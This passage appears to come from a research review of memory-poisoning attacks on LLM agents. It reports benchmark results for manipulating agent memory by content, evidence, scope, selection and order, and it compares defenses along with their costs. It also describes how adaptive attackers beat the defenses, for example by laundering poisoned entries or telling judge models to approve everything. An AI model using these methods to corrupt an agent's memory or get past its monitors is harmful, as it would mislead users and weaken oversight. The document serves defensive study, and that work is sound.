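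Copying was common enough to undermine repairs that delete only the original poisoned entry. In A-MEM, among later sessions that retrieved tuned poison, 63% retrieved at least one version written after the original poisoning.

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that manipulates five points in the process by which an agent turns experiences into memory. Suppose an agent learns from past cases when a refund needs a manager's approval. An attacker could put a false rule directly into memory (content) or add fake cases to the agent's history (evidence). The attacker could also make a practice that is right for small refunds seem right for all refunds (scope), influence which true cases the agent keeps (selection), or change the order in which it learns from them (path).

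Pan and colleagues compared clean and manipulated versions of 1,016 cases. They counted only questions that the agent answered as intended both without memory and with clean memory. The attack success rate is the share of those questions that the agent no longer answered as intended after the manipulation. The table gives these rates, in percent, for multiple-choice questions with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

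| What the attacker changes | No defense | Task Shield | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 31.7 | 30.3 | 31.7 |
| Evidence | 66.2 | 60.7 | 63.9 |
| Scope | 70.4 | 63.8 | 66.1 |
| Selection | 68.9 | 63.6 | 69.9 |
| Path | 56.8 | 53.0 | 21.4 |

A keyword filter changed none of these rates. Task Shield, which checks whether an agent's actions serve the user's task, helped slightly in every case. A-MemGuard helped greatly with the order of learning but very little elsewhere.

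The selection result is the clearest case for looking beyond individual entries. Every experience the agent kept was true, so a filter that removes false entries would not have changed its memory. The agent gave the intended answer in 28.8% of these cases when it learned from the attacker's selection and in 96.2% when it learned from the full set. The full set contains more evidence, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

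The order of experiences caused errors even without an attacker. When the agent learned from the same experiences in random order, it gave the intended answer in 77.5% of cases, compared with 42.1% in the attacker's order. Developers might therefore reduce the risk by having the agent reconsider all the experiences together instead of updating its rule after each one, though the benchmark's main tests don't measure the effect of this change.

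MemForm is limited as a comparison of designs because its two software versions share the same basic memory process. Another limit is that outsiders may seldom be able to choose which experiences an agent keeps or their order. The average attack success rate on multiple-choice questions ranged from 35% with Claude Sonnet 5 to 84% with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but Pan and colleagues warn against reading this as a safety ranking because each model had a different set of eligible questions.

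One small test suggests that the way a memory store represents information can provide some protection. *Ground Truth First* (2026) tested a store that recorded third-party statements as claims instead of facts. The agent never asserted a planted claim in 42 trials, even without extra enforcement. But those trials used only 14 different probes, so the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 19%.

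The GhostWriter study gives stronger evidence for filters because it applied AM-Sentry to five agent designs. Without a defense, agents acted on the planted memory about 60% of the time on average. Even ExpeL, the least vulnerable design, acted on it 28 to 63% of the time, depending on the model. With AM-Sentry's strictest setting and its screen at retrieval, the attack's average success rate fell below 12% with three models and to 20% with Llama. The undefended figure seems to count only memories that the agent retrieved, so the comparison is approximate.

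ExpeL also shows that a design can be safer against one attack and less safe against another. It stores past action plans as examples, which may have made the agent less likely to accept false facts as authoritative. But ordinary prompt injection succeeded against it 92% of the time.

MemoryDojo varied the memory system without testing defenses, and MemForm tested defenses on one basic memory process. Finding out whether filters work across memory systems would require testing every filter with every system and tuning the attack separately for each pair. If the same filters worked well in all the systems, developers could choose a memory system for its usefulness and protect it afterward. If the results still varied as much as they do in MemoryDojo, developers would need to consider security when choosing the memory system.

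### What does protection cost?

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, September 2026) measured four defenses when nobody was attacking. The study used the first 150 turns of five long conversations from LoCoMo, a memory benchmark, with 255 questions per run and three runs of each setup. The first defense looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, the second blocked turns that did not come from the user, and the third used a model to look for suspicious turns before they entered memory. The fourth, a reranker, used a model to decide whether to trust each retrieved memory.

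| Defense | Harmless items withheld | Change in accuracy (points) | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter | 0% of turns | +0.7 | 0% |
| Provenance check | 0% of turns | +0.8 | 0% |
| Suspicious-turn check | 0.4% of turns | +4.7 | 1.5% |
| Reranker | 2.2% of retrieved memories | +0.6 | 3.0% |
| All four | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories | +4.7 | 4.5% |

None of the defenses caused a measurable loss of accuracy, but the margins of error were 2.4 to 4.6 points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Bhowmik doesn't count the 4.7-point gain as a benefit, because blocking one turn changes what the agent extracts from later turns and because results varied even when nothing was blocked. For example, accuracy in one conversation differed by 9 points with the provenance check, which never blocked anything.

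Some of the reranker's mistakes don't show up in the agent's accuracy. The reranker withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. In an audit of 50 withheld memories, only two gave good grounds for suspicion. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but withholding them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only three cases. The agent usually had enough other information to answer, but it might not if the withheld memory were the only record of an account number or an allergy.

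Comparisons of defenses can easily go wrong when the conditions use different models. An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but Bhowmik later found that the reranker condition had used a different model from the baseline, and that this difference accounted for 2.9 of those points.

The provenance result provides almost no evidence about designs such as MemLineage or TMA-NM. LoCoMo doesn't record where each turn came from, so the software treated everything as the user's words and had nothing to block. The tests also involved answering questions, not sending email or making payments. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, which did include email tasks, refusing to save anything after the agent opened the inbox cut average task success by 20 to 29 points. That rule applies whenever the agent reads email, while Bhowmik's filters rarely acted.

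AM-Sentry falls between these extremes. Its test simulated five days of work and included changed deadlines and contact details, which a cautious filter might mistake for attacks. With the A-MEM design, the F1 score fell by up to 0.04 with most models. F1 measures how much an answer overlaps with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama again did worse, because it often rejected legitimate memories. A company that used a small model to save money could therefore get less protection and lose more useful information.

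Monitoring the agent's actions may have a bigger drawback. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) reports that the patterns in Leong's work separated attacks well in offline tests but almost always cause false alarms when harmless use follows the same sequence. For example, an agent may look up an address and then send an email as part of a legitimate task.

Unprotected memory can also become less useful during an attack. *Utility Under Attack* therefore measures how much of a memory's normal usefulness remains after poisoning. MemoryDojo found that poisoning reduced recall of earlier harmless conversations in three of its five systems. A fair estimate of a defense's effect on usefulness would account for both this loss and the loss when there is no attack.

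Researchers could compare these drawbacks by testing every defense on the same months of ordinary work, including email, changed addresses and facts that matter only once. They would count unfinished tasks, withheld memories, requests for approval and extra tokens, then repeat the work with attacks tuned to each defense. If a defense stopped most of the tuned attacks and barely raised those counts, it would weaken the argument that safety requires strict limits on memory. If only strict limits stopped the attacks, users would have to choose between convenience and security.

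### The defenses side by side

The success rates in the next table can't be used to rank the defenses, because they come from different attacks, models and definitions of success. For example, PromptArmor's figure covers detection before storage, while AM-Sentry's covers the whole attack. Results for the same defense can also differ widely between tests. A-MemGuard cut one attack's success rate from 100% to 6.4%, but in MemForm it reduced the average rate only from 58.8% to 50.6%. "Unmeasured" means the test behind the row gives no figure.

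| Defense | Stage | Best measured effect | Measured cost | Attackers who knew the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | Before writing | Flagged 67.7% of attacks | Flagged 1.0% of harmless texts | Unmeasured in MPBench |
| AM-Sentry, strictest setting | Write and retrieve | Average attack success below 12% with three models | F1 score up to 0.04 lower | Unmeasured |
| A-MemGuard | Retrieve | Attack success fell from 100% to 6.4% | Up to 12 points of accuracy; about twice the tokens | Many consistent forged entries defeated it |
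| MemAudit | After harm | Attack success fell from 83.3% to 0 | One replay per retrieved entry | Denser poisoning defeated it |
| MemLineage | Use | Banking attacks fell from 6 of 6 to 0 | Finished at most 4 of 6 user tasks | Laundering beat a simplified version in 47% of tests |
| TMA-NM | Use | Attack success fell from 68% to 0 | Finished 96% of ordinary tasks | Control of two trusted sources succeeded in 67% of tests |
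| SMSR | Retrieve | Attack success fell from 65.3% to 5.3% | 5 points of accuracy; ten model calls per question | Certified limit of 10.4% for one poisoned entry among 20 |
| No saving after inbox use | Write | Attack success fell from 100% to 0 | Task success fell from 86% to 57% | Yes, with attacks tuned to the rule |
| PerMIT | Retrieve and use | Attack success fell from 80% to 10% with Kimi K2.5 | Task success of 71 to 91% with Kimi K2.5, depending on the approver | Unmeasured |
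| RTW-A | Write, retrieve and use | Blocked all demonstrated attacks | Unmeasured | Proof, if the software checks every path |
| Mem0's expiry filter | Retrieve | Unsafe choices fell from 42.1% to 0 | Unmeasured | No attackers; the rules were outdated, not planted |

Expiry has the weakest evidence. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), whose trust scores include a decay factor, reports a test closer to a real attack. When an agent behaved well for a while and then began writing contradictory content, its trust score fell by 72%. However, a lower score doesn't necessarily mean fewer harmful actions.

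The last column matters because attackers can adapt. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) tested a defense in which one model keeps a separate record of what the user wants and another judges the agent's actions. Attackers who knew this told the first model to record their action as authorized, or told the second to approve everything. A version trained without reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) became much less effective against these attacks. AM-Sentry also uses models as judges, so its low attack rates may not hold against attackers who target those judges.

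Defenses that have held up against adaptive attacks include the warning against self-spreading text in *Mind Viruses*, though only on one model, and the restrictions on saving to memory in *Trojan Hippo Bench*.
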